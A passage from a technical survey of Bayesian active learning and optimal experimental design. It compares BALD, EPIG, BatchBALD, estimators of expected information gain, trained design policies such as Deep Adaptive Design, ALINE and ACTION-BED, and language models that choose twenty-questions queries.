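BALD treats all information about the parameters as equally valuable, but most people train a model for its predictions. Suppose a conservation group is training a classifier on wildlife-camera photos. One unknown parameter determines the label probabilities for daytime photos and an unrelated one determines them for night photos. Each parameter has two equally likely values. For a daytime photo, the two values give a 90% and a 10% chance of a positive label. For a night photo, they give 95% and 5%. BALD scores the night photo at 0.714 bits and the daytime photo at 0.531, so it chooses the night photo, even if the group will only classify daytime photos and the night label can't improve those predictions.

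BALD can collect an unlimited amount of useless information. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues prove this in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023), using a Gaussian process whose values are almost unrelated at points more than a few units apart. The prior and noise variances are both 1, and only the function's values between 0 and 1 matter. Readings at 10, 20, ..., 100 give about 0.5 bits each about the function, or 5 bits in total, but almost no information about the values that matter. With more readings spaced farther apart, the total grows without limit while the useful part shrinks to zero.

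Discarding irrelevant examples before applying BALD helps only if someone can recognise them in advance. Bickford Smith and colleagues point out that an unusual input can still share features with the inputs of interest, so its label may be useful.

### Choosing labels for better predictions

An older method already made predictions the target. Cohn, Ghahramani and Jordan (1996), in *Active Learning with Statistical Models*, started from the expected squared error of a prediction, which is the sum of three parts: the noise in the data, the squared bias of the learner and the variance of its predictions. The learner cannot reduce the noise, and they assumed that the bias was small, so they chose the example x that minimises the expected variance after its label arrives:

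$$\min_{x}\; \mathbb{E}_{p_*(x_*)}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{p(y \mid x)}\big[\mathrm{Var}\big(\hat y(x_*)\big) \text{ after adding } (x, y)\big] \Big].$$

Here ŷ(x\*) is the learner's prediction for an input x\* drawn from p\*, the distribution of inputs people will use the model on. The variance measures how much the prediction would change across the training sets that could have arisen, so the rule is a non-Bayesian counterpart of minimising expected posterior variance.

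Cohn and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated robot arm with two joints, where the task was to predict the position of the arm's tip from the joint angles. In each run, the training set grew from one random example to 500. To choose each new example, the program compared 64 random candidates by their effect on the predicted variance at 64 other random points. With a model made of 60 Gaussian distributions, the mean squared error was consistently about a third of that from random selection. The rule also clearly beat random selection with a second model, which fits a separate weighted line around each point.

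They found neural networks much less convenient, because each new example required retraining the network and inverting a matrix with a row for every parameter. Their criterion also leaves out bias, so it can lead to poor choices when the model is too simple for the data.

Bickford Smith and colleagues use entropy instead of variance. Their *expected predictive information gain*, or EPIG, measures how much the label of x is expected to reveal about the label y\* of a random input x\*:

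$$\mathrm{EPIG}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{p_*(x_*)}\Big[ H\big(p(y_* \mid x_*)\big) - \mathbb{E}_{p(y \mid x)}\big[H\big(p(y_* \mid x_*, x, y)\big)\big] \Big].$$

For classification, maximising EPIG is the same as minimising the log loss that the model expects on new examples after learning from the label.

In the wildlife example, the labels of two daytime photos agree 82% of the time, so one provides 1 − h(0.18) = 0.320 bits about the other. A night label provides no information about a daytime label. If later use included night photos, EPIG would weight each photo's score by its type's share of later use. It would choose the night photo only if night photos made up more than about 37% of later use.

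When all the predictions are Gaussian, EPIG has an exact formula, which *Constrained Bayesian Experimental Design via Online Planning* (2026) uses to choose measurements under cost limits:

$$\mathrm{EPIG}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{p_*(x_*)}\left[\tfrac12 \log_2 \frac{\mathrm{Var}(y)\,\mathrm{Var}(y_*)}{\mathrm{Var}(y)\,\mathrm{Var}(y_*) - \mathrm{Cov}(y, y_*)^2}\right].$$

In the Gaussian process above, where the correlation between function values a distance d apart is exp(−d²), a reading at the target input provides 0.208 bits of information about a new reading there. A reading one unit away provides 0.025 bits, and a reading nine units away provides practically none. BALD scores all three readings at 0.5 bits.

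EPIG requires the experimenter to specify what kind of inputs people will use the model on. Houlsby and colleagues had defended targeting the parameters partly because these inputs are often unknown. Bickford Smith and colleagues suggest using the pool itself as a substitute, or unlabelled examples that privacy rules prevent anyone from labelling. If the experimenter knows only the class proportions in later use, the program can use the model's predictions to draw examples from the pool in roughly those proportions.

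They compared EPIG with BALD and random selection in three sets of experiments:

- **Artificial data.** A Gaussian process classifier learned to separate two classes of points from 50 labels, in 100 repeated runs. With a pool of 100,000 points, BALD was much less accurate than random selection because it chose extreme points, and larger pools made it worse. EPIG avoided this failure.
- **Telescope readings, satellite images and speech recordings.** With 300 labels and either a random forest (a collection of decision trees) or a neural network, EPIG was clearly more accurate than BALD in some cases and matched it in others.
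- **Handwritten digits.** A neural network learned from 300 labelled images in the MNIST collection. EPIG beat both BALD and random selection, even when the pool substituted for the inputs of interest. Its advantage over BALD was largest when the task was to tell 1s from 7s but the pool contained all ten digits.

Later work adapts EPIG to other goals. *Causal-EPIG* (2025) chooses data to predict how much a treatment would help different people. *Loss-Driven Bayesian Active Learning* (2026) derives a version that gives some labels more weight, for cases where some mistakes are worse than others. *Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning* (2025) points out that the standard form for Gaussian processes leaves out what a label reveals about the kernel's settings, such as how quickly the function varies.

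### Choosing several examples at once

Retraining a neural network after each label is slow, and a specialist who labels medical scans cannot wait for the model to retrain between scans. Programs therefore often request labels in batches. The obvious method, taking the b examples with the highest individual scores, counts overlapping information more than once.

Suppose the pool contains several near-copies of input 2 from the galaxy example, each worth 0.531 bits. Labelling one copy makes a label for the next less useful, so two of them provide only 0.742 bits together. If another image provides 0.4 bits about an unrelated unknown, a batch of that image and one copy provides 0.931 bits, but ranking images by their individual scores chooses the two copies. With ten copies, the scores add up to 5.31 bits, although there is only 1 bit to learn.

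Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019), in *BatchBALD*, score the batch as a whole by the information that all its labels together provide:

$$\mathrm{BatchBALD}(x_1, \dots, x_b) = H\big(p(y_1, \dots, y_b \mid x_1, \dots, x_b)\big) - \sum_{i=1}^{b} \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta)}\Big[H\big(p(y_i \mid x_i, \theta)\big)\Big].$$

Because the labels are independent once θ is known, the last term is a simple sum and the score has diminishing returns. A program can therefore build the batch one example at a time and be guaranteed at least 63% of the best possible score. The joint entropy is harder to calculate, because ten images with ten possible labels each have 10 billion combinations of labels. Kirsch and colleagues calculate it exactly for roughly the first four examples in a batch, then estimate it from 10,000 random combinations.

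The method was tested on MNIST with Monte Carlo dropout and batches of ten. The table shows how many labels each method needed to reach a given accuracy. The first two rows are medians over six runs.

| Method | Labels for 90% accuracy | Labels for 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BatchBALD | 90 | 200 |
| Ten highest BALD scores | 120 | 250 |
| Ten highest BALD scores, in earlier published work | 145 | 335 |

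BatchBALD with batches of ten performed almost as well as BALD did when the network was retrained after every label. Kirsch and colleagues also made a pool with three slightly different copies of every training image. On this pool, choosing the ten images with the highest BALD scores was worse than random selection, while BatchBALD still performed well.

### Recent comparisons with random selection

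The experiments above date from 1996 to 2023, and most used small models trained from scratch. Researchers still use and extend the rules. Comparisons from 2025 and 2026 cover larger models and more practical problems, and in some of them random selection does as well as the rules.

Active learning can be worse than random selection when labels are very scarce. *Active Learning for Deep Learning-Based Hemodynamic Parameter Estimation* (2025) trained a neural network to estimate properties of blood flow. Random selection gave the largest improvement with 4, 8, 16 and 32 training examples, but the active strategies were significantly better with 64 and 128. A likely reason is that a model trained on very few labels gives poor estimates of which examples would improve it most. All the models trained on 32 or fewer examples were far worse than one trained on 1,000.

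According to the review *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026), active learning can also match or trail random selection when batches are large or when later use differs from the training data. The review also warns against comparing an active strategy with a single random run, because the reported accuracy of random selection varies by up to 13% between studies that use the same data and settings.

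Starting from a capable model can also leave little room for improvement. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) studied how to choose the pairs of answers used to train a language model on preferences. Its rule selected pairs the model was uncertain about, then filtered them by the difference in estimated quality between the two answers. With the same number of labels, the gain over random selection was negligible. The paper suggests that simple methods can be competitive when the model has already learned a great deal and generates the candidate answers itself.

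Other language-model results favour active selection. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) trained a model to grade the individual steps of an answer. Training on 256,000 examples chosen actively from a pool of more than a million gave significantly better results on the ProcessBench test than training on 256,000 chosen at random. In engineering, *Active transfer learning for structural health monitoring* (2025) found that uncertainty sampling improved a classifier faster than random selection and gave a better final model.

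Which method does better can also depend on how accuracy is measured. *Stream-Based Active Learning with Cooperative Neural Networks for Data-Efficient Partial Inverse Design* (2026) trained networks to help design the rubber channel that guides a car window. Active selection reached an R² (the share of the variation in the data that a model explains) of 0.96 with 15,000 labels, while random selection needed 30,000. With about 76,000 labels, active selection reached 0.984, compared with 0.974 for the best random result, which used 60,000. But its average absolute error was higher, at 0.063 against 0.050. R² is based on squared errors, which give large errors more weight, so active selection must have reduced the largest errors while making typical ones worse. Someone who cares about typical accuracy would prefer the random sample.

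### When the update is only approximately Bayesian

BALD and EPIG estimate how much a label will teach a learner that applies Bayes' rule exactly, but neural networks do not learn this way. Kirsch and colleagues, for example, reset their network after each batch, retrained it on all the labels, and stopped when its accuracy on a separate set of examples had declined for three passes through the data. The retrained network's beliefs need not match the exact Bayesian update on which the scores are based.

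In the galaxy example, a learner can go wrong by updating too little or too much. A label for input 2 should raise the probability of one hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.9, but one learner might raise it only to 0.7 and another to 0.99. If the model is otherwise correct, the favoured hypothesis is still right 90% of the time.

| Learner | Probability of the favoured hypothesis | Entropy afterwards (bits) | Actual average log loss (bits) |
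|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.9 | 0.469 | 0.469 |
| Reacts too weakly | 0.7 | 0.881 | 0.637 |
| Reacts too strongly | 0.99 | 0.081 | 0.677 |

The learner that reacts too strongly ends with the lowest entropy and the worst log loss. The log loss was 1 bit before the label, so both inexact learners benefit from the label, but by much less than the 0.531 bits that BALD predicts. They might learn more from another example with a lower BALD score.

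*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* identifies two sources of error in such scores. The program simulates labels from its own model instead of observing them in the real world, and it assumes an update that the learner may not perform. Both errors are likely to grow with the number of labels the program looks ahead.

The same paper argues against a common interpretation of BALD as the amount of predictive uncertainty that more data would remove. Suppose each label is the toss of a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The next toss has 1 bit of predictive entropy, and its BALD score is 0.279 bits. If the coin always lands heads, unlimited data would remove the whole bit. If the coin is fair, they would remove none. The BALD score is the average reduction over all possible coins, so it can differ greatly from the reduction for a particular coin.

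In the paper's active-learning tests, BALD chose better examples than predictive entropy, although predictive entropy was usually the better estimate of the long-run reduction. The authors suggest that BALD is useful because it estimates how much information the next label will provide about the parameters. In their tests with simple models, BALD estimated this more accurately than it estimated the long-run reduction.

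Approximate beliefs also depend on settings that have little to do with the data. Walmsley and colleagues used the conventional dropout rate, which switches off half the network's units, and noted that a higher rate generally gives higher uncertainty estimates. A demonstration of the software library laplax applies MacKay's criterion to a network with 2,209 parameters and 11 training points. With an arbitrary initial value for the prior's precision (the inverse of its variance), the estimated uncertainty was too large to fit on the chart. Tuning the precision to the training points raised it from 0.0001 to about 2,560, and the estimates then roughly matched the network's actual errors.

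## Estimating the criterion and training design policies

BALD takes little computation when a label has only a few possible values, because a program can add up the terms for each value. Most experiments instead produce a continuous reading or a long list of readings, and then even the gain from a single design is hard to calculate. Written as one average over simulated experiments, the outcome-entropy form of the gain is

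$$\mathrm{EIG}(\xi) = \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta)\,p(y \mid \theta, \xi)}\Big[ \log p(y \mid \theta, \xi) - \log p(y \mid \xi) \Big].$$

The first probability comes from the likelihood. The second, p(y | ξ), is the probability of the outcome averaged over the prior on the target, and it rarely has a formula. The EIG is therefore an average that involves the logarithm of another average. Random sampling can estimate an ordinary average without bias, but taking the logarithm of that estimate introduces bias.

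### Nested Monte Carlo

The simplest remedy is *nested Monte Carlo*, which runs one random simulation inside another. The program draws S target values θₛ from the prior and simulates an outcome yₛ for each. For every outcome, it then averages the likelihood over M fresh target values θ′ from the prior, which gives an estimate of p(yₛ | ξ):

$$\widehat{\mathrm{EIG}}(\xi) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \log \frac{p(y_s \mid \theta_s, \xi)}{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y_s \mid \theta'_m, \xi)}.$$

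This estimate is too high on average because the formula subtracts the logarithm of the inner average, and random errors in the inner average lower that logarithm on average. This happens because a logarithm falls more steeply below a point than it rises above it. In the medical test, the true gain is 0.211 bits, but the estimate averages 0.456 bits when M is 1.

Rainforth and colleagues give the mean squared error as roughly a/S + b/M², where a and b depend on the problem. The estimate takes S × M likelihood evaluations. For a given number of evaluations, the error is smallest when M is proportional to the square root of S, and the mean squared error then falls as the number of evaluations to the power −2/3. Cutting the typical error to a tenth therefore takes about 1,000 times as much computation, compared with 100 times for an ordinary average.

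Computing time matters most in engineering, where a single model run can be a long physical simulation. In *Efficient Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Expensive Computational Models*, Dinkel, Ana and colleagues (2026) save runs by using the same S target values in both the outer and the inner average. For each outcome, they leave the value that generated it out of the inner average. Including it would add a large negative bias, because an outcome is usually more probable under that value than under a random one.

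They also found that the upward bias of nested Monte Carlo usually grows with the true gain. The bias therefore exaggerates the differences between designs, which makes the best one easier to identify, while including the generating value shrinks those differences. Their algorithm starts with a few samples for every candidate design, drops the designs that are probably worse than the current best, and runs the model further only for the rest.

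Another method removes the bias. Takashi Goda and colleagues published it in 2022, and Rainforth and colleagues explain how it works. The program starts with a rough estimate from a few inner samples and adds a series of corrections. Each correction is the difference between an estimate from a larger set of samples and the average of two estimates from the halves of that set. The series is infinite, so the program computes one correction chosen at random and divides it by the probability of choosing it. The expected value of the resulting estimate is exactly the EIG, and the typical error falls at the ordinary Monte Carlo rate.

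Sampling from the prior wastes most of the samples when the data are very informative. If the tests on the 1-kilometre pipe would narrow the leak's location to a 1-metre stretch, only about one prior sample in a thousand falls within it. Drawing the inner samples from an approximate posterior, and weighting them to correct for the change, reduces the waste.

### Lower bounds on the gain

A program that searches for the best design does not need the exact EIG if it can raise a lower bound on it. The *contrastive* bound comes from a small change to nested Monte Carlo. The inner average now includes the value θ₀ that generated the outcome, together with L other values from the prior:

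$$\mathrm{EIG}(\xi) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\left[ \log \frac{p(y \mid \theta_0, \xi)}{\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L} p(y \mid \theta_l, \xi)} \right].$$

The score is high when the outcome picks out the true value from a line-up of L + 1 candidates. It can never exceed log(L + 1), because the sum in the denominator includes the numerator. For the medical test, the two methods give these averages, in bits:

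| Samples in the inner average (M or L) | Nested Monte Carlo | Contrastive bound | Ceiling on the contrastive bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.456 | 0.096 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.239 | 0.186 | 3.46 |
| 100 | 0.214 | 0.208 | 6.66 |

The true gain of 0.211 bits always lies between the two averages, so calculating both shows how accurate they are. The ceiling has no practical effect here, but it matters for long runs of informative experiments. A run that gains 18 nats, or about 26 bits, would need at least 66 million contrastive samples for the bound to reach that figure.

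The *variational* bound has no such ceiling. It replaces the true posterior with an approximation q(θ | y), usually the output of a neural network:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(\xi) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta)\,p(y \mid \theta, \xi)}\Big[ \log q(\theta \mid y) - \log p(\theta) \Big].$$

The shortfall is the average KL divergence of the true posterior from q, so the bound is exact when q is exact. Suppose the doctor's approximation gives a 30% chance of the condition after a positive test instead of the correct 50%, and is exact after a negative test. The bound is then 0.188 bits, below the exact value of 0.211. Computing the bound requires only the prior density and simulated pairs of target and outcome. It therefore works for *implicit* models, which are simulators that generate outcomes but give no formula for their probabilities.

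A program can also learn an approximation to p(y | ξ), the intractable term in the EIG. Using the approximation in its place gives an upper bound on the EIG. Because the program learns the approximation once and reuses it for every sample in the average, the computation for the two steps adds instead of multiplying. Rainforth and colleagues note that this can in theory restore the ordinary Monte Carlo rate, though in practice the quality of the approximation limits the accuracy.

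*Variational, Monte Carlo and Policy-Based Approaches to Bayesian Experimental Design* (Foster, 2021) improves the design and the approximate posterior together in one gradient search. This works with a lower bound because raising it requires a better design or a better approximation. A search could raise an upper bound just by making the approximation worse.

### Training a network to choose the designs

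An experimenter who follows the greedy rule has to update the posterior and search for a new design after every outcome, perhaps while a participant waits. Huan and Marzouk's policies from 2016 planned ahead, but they took the posterior as their input, so the experimenter still had to calculate it at each step. *Deep Adaptive Design*, which Foster and three colleagues introduced in 2021, moves all the heavy computation to before the experiment. A neural network takes the history as its input and outputs the next design. Training repeats these steps:

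1. Draw a target value θ₀ from the prior, and L contrastive values to compare it with.
2. Feed the network the empty history to get the first design, simulate an outcome using θ₀, and add both to the history. Continue until the run has all N experiments.
3. Score the run with the contrastive bound, using the probability of the whole history under θ₀ and under each contrastive value.
4. Calculate how a small change in each of the network's weights would affect the average score over a large batch of runs, and move the weights in the direction that raises it.

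The score covers the whole run, so training can favour an uninformative early experiment that makes later ones more useful. The network therefore approximates the solution of the Bellman equation without a table of beliefs. Once training ends, choosing a design takes a single pass through the network, and the same network can be used for every participant in a study.

The last step needs derivatives of the score with respect to the weights. When the noise is Gaussian, the program can write each outcome as a predicted value plus a random number drawn in advance, so the outcome changes smoothly with the design. A yes-or-no answer does not change smoothly, so the program can instead use REINFORCE, which estimates the derivatives from how the design changes the probability of the answer.

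Discrete designs cause a similar difficulty. *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (Lejeune Herman, Strouwen and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to experiments that set each of many factors to a high or a low level and look for the few that matter. With 12 factors there are 4,096 combinations. The program uses the discrete levels when it simulates a run and a smooth approximation when it calculates derivatives. The goal is only to find which factors are active, so the effect sizes and the noise level are nuisance parameters, which the program averages out with a formula instead of sampling.

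They warn that training can collapse, leaving a network that picks nearly the same design at every step, and they add a penalty on extreme outputs to prevent it. Repeating a design usually adds less information than trying a new one, but their claim that it adds none is too strong, because a second reading still helps average out the noise. In simulations, their policy matched or beat the strongest non-adaptive Bayesian method, and its advantage was largest when there were few experiments relative to the number of factors.

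### Reinforcement learning and ALINE

Reinforcement learning trains a policy from rewards, without needing derivatives through the simulated experiment. *TESTBED* (Kerrigan, Hedman and colleagues, 2026) explains that RL-BOED (Tom Blau and colleagues, 2022) was meant for discrete designs and models without usable derivatives. RL-BOED keeps the contrastive score but splits it into one reward per experiment, equal to the rise in the score after that outcome. The rewards add up to the final score, so the goal is the same, but it is easier to tell which experiments raised the score. A second network, the *critic*, learns to predict the total future reward from a history and a proposed design. Training then moves the design network towards designs with high predicted reward.

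Shen and Chen (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design in Infinite Dimensions*, used reinforcement learning to place sensors that track a contaminant. The unknown is a whole field of values, and each simulated run requires solving an equation for how the contaminant spreads. They gave a single reward at the end of each run, because rewarding every stage would require computing a posterior after each one. Under their criterion, a form of D-optimality, the total reward is the same either way. They also replaced the equation solver with a neural network that approximates it, which made the calculations about 100 times faster. The trained policy did better than random placement and learned to move sensors upstream towards the source.

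ALINE, by Daolang Huang and colleagues (2025), trains one network with two parts, one that picks each design from a finite pool of candidates and one that outputs an approximate posterior over the target. The reward for each experiment is the increase in the log probability that this posterior assigns to the target's true value, so training uses the variational bound instead of the contrastive one. Training starts with the posterior part alone, on random designs, and then continues with both parts together.

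ALINE's stated objective is to maximise the information gained over the whole run, but Kerrigan and colleagues point out that its training formula credits each design only with its own immediate reward, so the resulting policy is greedy.

### ACTION-BED: training on the final loss

All these methods estimate information, and all have to deal with the intractable average inside it. ACTION-BED, the method that Rossa and colleagues derived from Bayesian decision theory, avoids that average by working with the loss from the final decision. The expected future loss contains a minimum over actions for each possible history. Choosing the best action separately for every history is the same as choosing the best rule that maps histories to actions, so the minimum can move outside the average:

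$$\mathrm{EFL}(\pi) = \min_{\pi_a}\; \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta)\,p(h_N \mid \theta, \pi)}\Big[ \ell\big(\pi_a(h_N), \theta\big) \Big].$$

Here π_a is the rule that picks the action. Suppose that treating a healthy patient costs £100 and failing to treat a sick one costs £1,000, and the doctor sees the result of the first medical test. There are four possible rules:

| Rule | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Treat only after a positive result | £19 |
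| Always treat | £90 |
| Never treat | £100 |
| Treat only after a negative result | £171 |

A program can estimate all four losses by simulating patients, applying each rule and averaging the costs. It doesn't need to calculate the probability that a patient with a positive result is sick. The lowest figure, £19, equals the expected loss of a doctor who works out the posterior and then acts optimally.

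ACTION-BED uses one neural network as the design policy and another as the action rule. It draws a target value, simulates a run with the design network, feeds the finished history to the action network, and calculates the loss. It then adjusts both networks to reduce the average loss. If the loss is squared error, the action network only has to learn the posterior mean, which is simpler than a whole posterior. If the action is to report a distribution and the loss is the log loss, the method optimises the variational bound with a learned policy.

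### ACTION-BED's results

Rossa and colleagues compared ACTION-BED with Deep Adaptive Design, ALINE and random designs. After training each rival's design network, they froze it and trained an action network on the data it gathered. The table below covers three tasks. In the first, the experimenter takes 30 readings of signal strength to locate two hidden sources in a plane. In the other two, the experimenter applies torques to a single or double pendulum over 50 steps to learn physical properties such as its masses and lengths. The results are for action networks trained on squared error, and information is reported as the contrastive lower bound, in nats.

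| Task | Measure | ACTION-BED | Deep Adaptive Design | ALINE | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two sources | Squared error | 0.0055 | 0.056 | 0.0021 | 0.224 |
| | Information | 11.6 | 12.9 | 14.8 | 8.3 |
| Single pendulum | Squared error | 0.0060 | 0.0072 | 0.0235 | 0.0290 |
| | Information | 3.7 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Double pendulum | Squared error | 0.00011 | 0.00021 | 0.00112 | 0.00200 |
| | Information | 10.7 | 11.4 | 9.3 | 8.3 |

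On the double pendulum, Deep Adaptive Design gathered slightly more information, but ACTION-BED had about half the squared error. The information estimates are uncertain and their ranges overlap, with upper bounds of 14.8 nats for Deep Adaptive Design and 12.7 for ACTION-BED. Even if the difference in information is real, the results do not conflict, because information and squared error can rank designs in opposite orders, as they did for the two-pixel image.

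ALINE had the lowest squared error when locating the two sources, though its training took about 2.5 times as long. Rossa and colleagues suggest that its reward after every experiment helps it find the sources efficiently. ALINE did much worse than the other trained methods on both pendulums, which they attribute to these tasks needing more planning ahead.

They also trained ACTION-BED on a *quadratic-logarithmic loss*, which adds the logarithm of the squared error to the squared error and so still rewards improvements when errors are already small. In the source task, this version gathered at least 17.1 nats, more than either of the other methods, although it was trained without any estimate of information. Rossa and colleagues suggest that the ceiling on the contrastive bound limited Deep Adaptive Design. Typical errors were also much smaller with this loss, but a few large ones raised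 the mean squared error to 0.028, five times that of the version trained on squared error.

The last task was to recognise a handwritten digit from five noisy patches of 5 by 5 pixels. ACTION-BED classified 97.4% of test images correctly, compared with 95.1% for a version of Deep Adaptive Design for implicit models, 91.6% for ALINE and 81.8% for the original Deep Adaptive Design. The comparison with the original Deep Adaptive Design is weak evidence about the training method, because that version needs an explicit likelihood and so its target was the whole image instead of the digit.

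Most of the main results come from a single training run per method, and the error bars cover only variation between simulated experiments. Rossa and colleagues repeated the source and single-pendulum tasks for ACTION-BED and Deep Adaptive Design, and ran further repeats with smaller networks. The trends were the same in these repeats.

An action network trained with one design network did much worse on data gathered by another, so the two have to be used together. Retraining the action network for a fixed design network gave results only slightly worse than training both together.

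### An equal-time comparison

Kerrigan and colleagues built TestBED, an open-source library, partly because papers in this field had used different tasks, networks and training budgets. Their November 2026 comparison covers eight simulated tasks. They trained every policy for 12 hours on identical hardware, with five repeats, and gave the design networks the same structure wherever possible. They measured the information with a billion contrastive samples per run, which raises the ceiling on the estimate to 20.7 nats.

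One task is to locate two sources, and three others involve mechanical systems. In the rest, the experimenter asks people to choose between money now and money later, asks them to compare baskets of goods, takes blood samples after a dose of a drug, or measures the speed of an enzyme reaction. The table gives lower bounds on the information gained, in nats. The "learned posterior" column shows results for the variational bound with a design policy, and the ACTION-BED column shows the better of two versions with different losses.

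| Task | Random | Static | Deep Adaptive Design | Learned posterior | RL-BOED | ALINE | ACTION-BED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two sources | 8.30 | 8.87 | 14.33 | 17.85 | 12.19 | 14.69 | 18.56 |
| Money now or later | 2.06 | 2.57 | 4.81 | 4.61 | 4.23 | 4.50 | 4.71 |
| Baskets of goods | 9.70 | 11.25 | 12.64 | 14.32 | 14.94 | 14.66 | 15.77 |
| Drug in the blood | 3.37 | 4.05 | 4.08 | 4.04 | 4.01 | 3.81 | 3.71 |
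| Enzyme reaction | 4.98 | 5.98 | 6.01 | 5.91 | 5.95 | 5.98 | 5.63 |
| Single pendulum | 2.34 | 3.98 | 3.95 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 2.63 | 3.96 |
| Cart and pole | 4.73 | 7.15 | 7.19 | 7.05 | 6.89 | 4.74 | 6.73 |
| Double pendulum | 8.47 | 12.31 | 12.05 | 11.57 | 11.59 | 8.07 | 11.33 |

No method is best overall. On the last five tasks, the static design has the highest figure or is within 0.04 nats of it. Adapting to the outcomes helps greatly in the first three tasks. For example, a reading far from both sources gives little information, so the experimenter needs the early readings to know where to take the later ones.

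The priors probably explain much of the difference. In the mechanical tasks, the experimenter already knows each mass and length to within about 10%, so the best sequence of pushes is nearly the same whatever the true values are. This resembles the linear-Gaussian case, where adapting gains nothing. Kerrigan and colleagues conclude that such tasks have limited power to distinguish between methods.

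ALINE gathered less information than random designs on the double pendulum and about the same amount on the cart and pole. Kerrigan and colleagues attribute this to its greedy training and its finite pool of candidates. An error in their code is unlikely to be the cause, because the code reproduced ALINE's published results on two tasks almost exactly.

The methods rank differently on squared error, which Kerrigan and colleagues measured by training a small network to estimate the target from each method's data. One of the ACTION-BED versions had the lowest error, or was within about 4% of it, on every task except the enzyme reaction, where the static design did better.

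On the drug task, the two measures rank ACTION-BED and random blood sampling in opposite orders. ACTION-BED trained on squared error gathered 2.75 nats, less than the 3.37 from random sampling, but its squared error was 0.49 against 0.94. Of the three unknowns, the volume through which the drug spreads has by far the largest numerical range, so nearly all of the squared error comes from it. ACTION-BED trained on a loss that also includes the logarithm of the error reached a lower squared error of 0.39, so training on the final measure does not guarantee the best result on it.

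### Telling the network which step it is on

The comparison also tested details that papers often treat as incidental. Older design networks use a structure called *DeepSets*, which turns each past experiment into a list of numbers and adds the lists together. Newer ones use *attention*, which lets the network give different weights to different past experiments. Recent networks also receive the number of the current step as an input. Kerrigan and colleagues varied both features in the source task, where random designs gain 8.30 nats:

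| Method | Attention, with step number | Attention, without | DeepSets, with step number | DeepSets, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Adaptive Design | 14.33 | 5.65 | 15.42 | 12.05 |
| ACTION-BED | 18.56 | 9.42 | 15.82 | 9.58 |
| RL-BOED | 12.19 | 12.12 | 12.02 | 12.06 |

Without the step number, Deep Adaptive Design with attention did worse than random designs. The step number matters because the value of an experiment depends on both the current belief and how many experiments remain, as in the chemist's choice between three readings. A network can in principle count the experiments in the history, but common operations such as averaging make counting difficult. RL-BOED performed about as well without the step number. Kerrigan and colleagues suggest that its rewards at every step and its critic make up for the missing input.

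The number of contrastive samples also matters. The main comparison trained Deep Adaptive Design with 2,000 samples, which caps the score at 7.6 nats. Training reached that ceiling within the first hour, after which better policies no longer scored higher. In a separate test with three hours of training, policies gained 12.6 nats with 256 contrastive samples and 14.6 with either 4,096 or 16,384. The largest setting allowed only about a third as many weight updates as the smallest, so fewer but more accurate updates were better. Three hours with 4,096 samples did as well as the 12 hours in the main comparison.

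### What this means for earlier rankings

Some published rankings may reflect the choice of network more than the method. In the source task, Deep Adaptive Design beats ACTION-BED by 2.5 nats when the network uses DeepSets without the step number, but ACTION-BED wins by 4.2 nats when the network uses attention and the step number.

On the source task, Rossa and colleagues reported a lower squared error for ALINE (0.0021) than for ACTION-BED (0.0055), but Kerrigan and colleagues found a higher one (0.051 against 0.009). Yet ALINE's designs yielded nearly the same information in both studies, at least 14.8 and 14.7 nats respectively. The change in ALINE's error probably has more to do with the network that turned the data into an estimate than with the designs. Squared error measured this way depends on both, so it is weak evidence about the designs alone.

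ACTION-BED still beat Deep Adaptive Design on the double pendulum, but by less than Rossa and colleagues reported. When trained on squared error, it had 27% less error, compared with about 50% less in their results. The static design, which they did not test, had the same error as Deep Adaptive Design and gathered more information than any trained policy.

The static designs had some advantages in training, since Kerrigan and colleagues gave them at least twice as many contrastive samples as Deep Adaptive Design and kept the best of five attempts for each. But the best policy always does at least as well as the best static design, so when a trained policy does worse, as Deep Adaptive Design does by 0.26 nats on the double pendulum, the cause is the training or the network. An experimenter who has trained a policy for a new problem should therefore also optimise a static design, which is preferable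 if it does as well because it is easier to run.

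## Language models that choose their questions by expected information gain

A trained design policy still needs someone to specify a model, with a prior, a likelihood and a set of possible designs. A program that guesses which animal a person is thinking of has none of these ready-made, because the target could be any animal and the design could be any question in English. A language model can supply them by listing plausible animals, writing questions, and estimating how likely each answer would be if a given animal were the right one.

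Most work on this idea uses the game of twenty questions. The exact theory of noisy yes-or-no questions does not cover this game, because the target is discrete and some questions have much clearer answers than others.

### From a list of hypotheses to a question

Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, describe a program that repeats these steps on every turn:

1. Ask the language model for a varied list of hypotheses that fit the answers so far, and aim for at least 15.
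2. Delete any hypothesis under which the language model gives an earlier answer a probability below 0.2, and weight the rest equally.
3. Ask the language model for 15 questions that would split the list into roughly equal groups.
4. For each question and each hypothesis, obtain the probability of every possible answer, supposing that the hypothesis is true.
5. Calculate the expected information gain of each question, ask the best one and record the answer.

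Step 5 uses the same formula as BALD, with equally weighted hypotheses in place of parameter settings. Suppose the list contains four animals, and the language model gives these probabilities of a "yes":

| Question | Bat | Otter | Penguin | Trout | Entropy of the answer (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a mammal? | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| Does it live in water? | 0% | 50% | 50% | 100% | 1 | 0.5 |
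| Is it cute? | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1 | 0 |

All three answers are equally hard to predict, so answer entropy alone cannot tell the questions apart, for the same reason that uncertainty sampling could not tell the galaxy images apart. Choudhury and colleagues point out that several earlier methods used answer entropy on the assumption that the hypothesis completely determines the answer. Dropping this assumption takes no extra calls to the language model, since both terms of the formula use the same probabilities.

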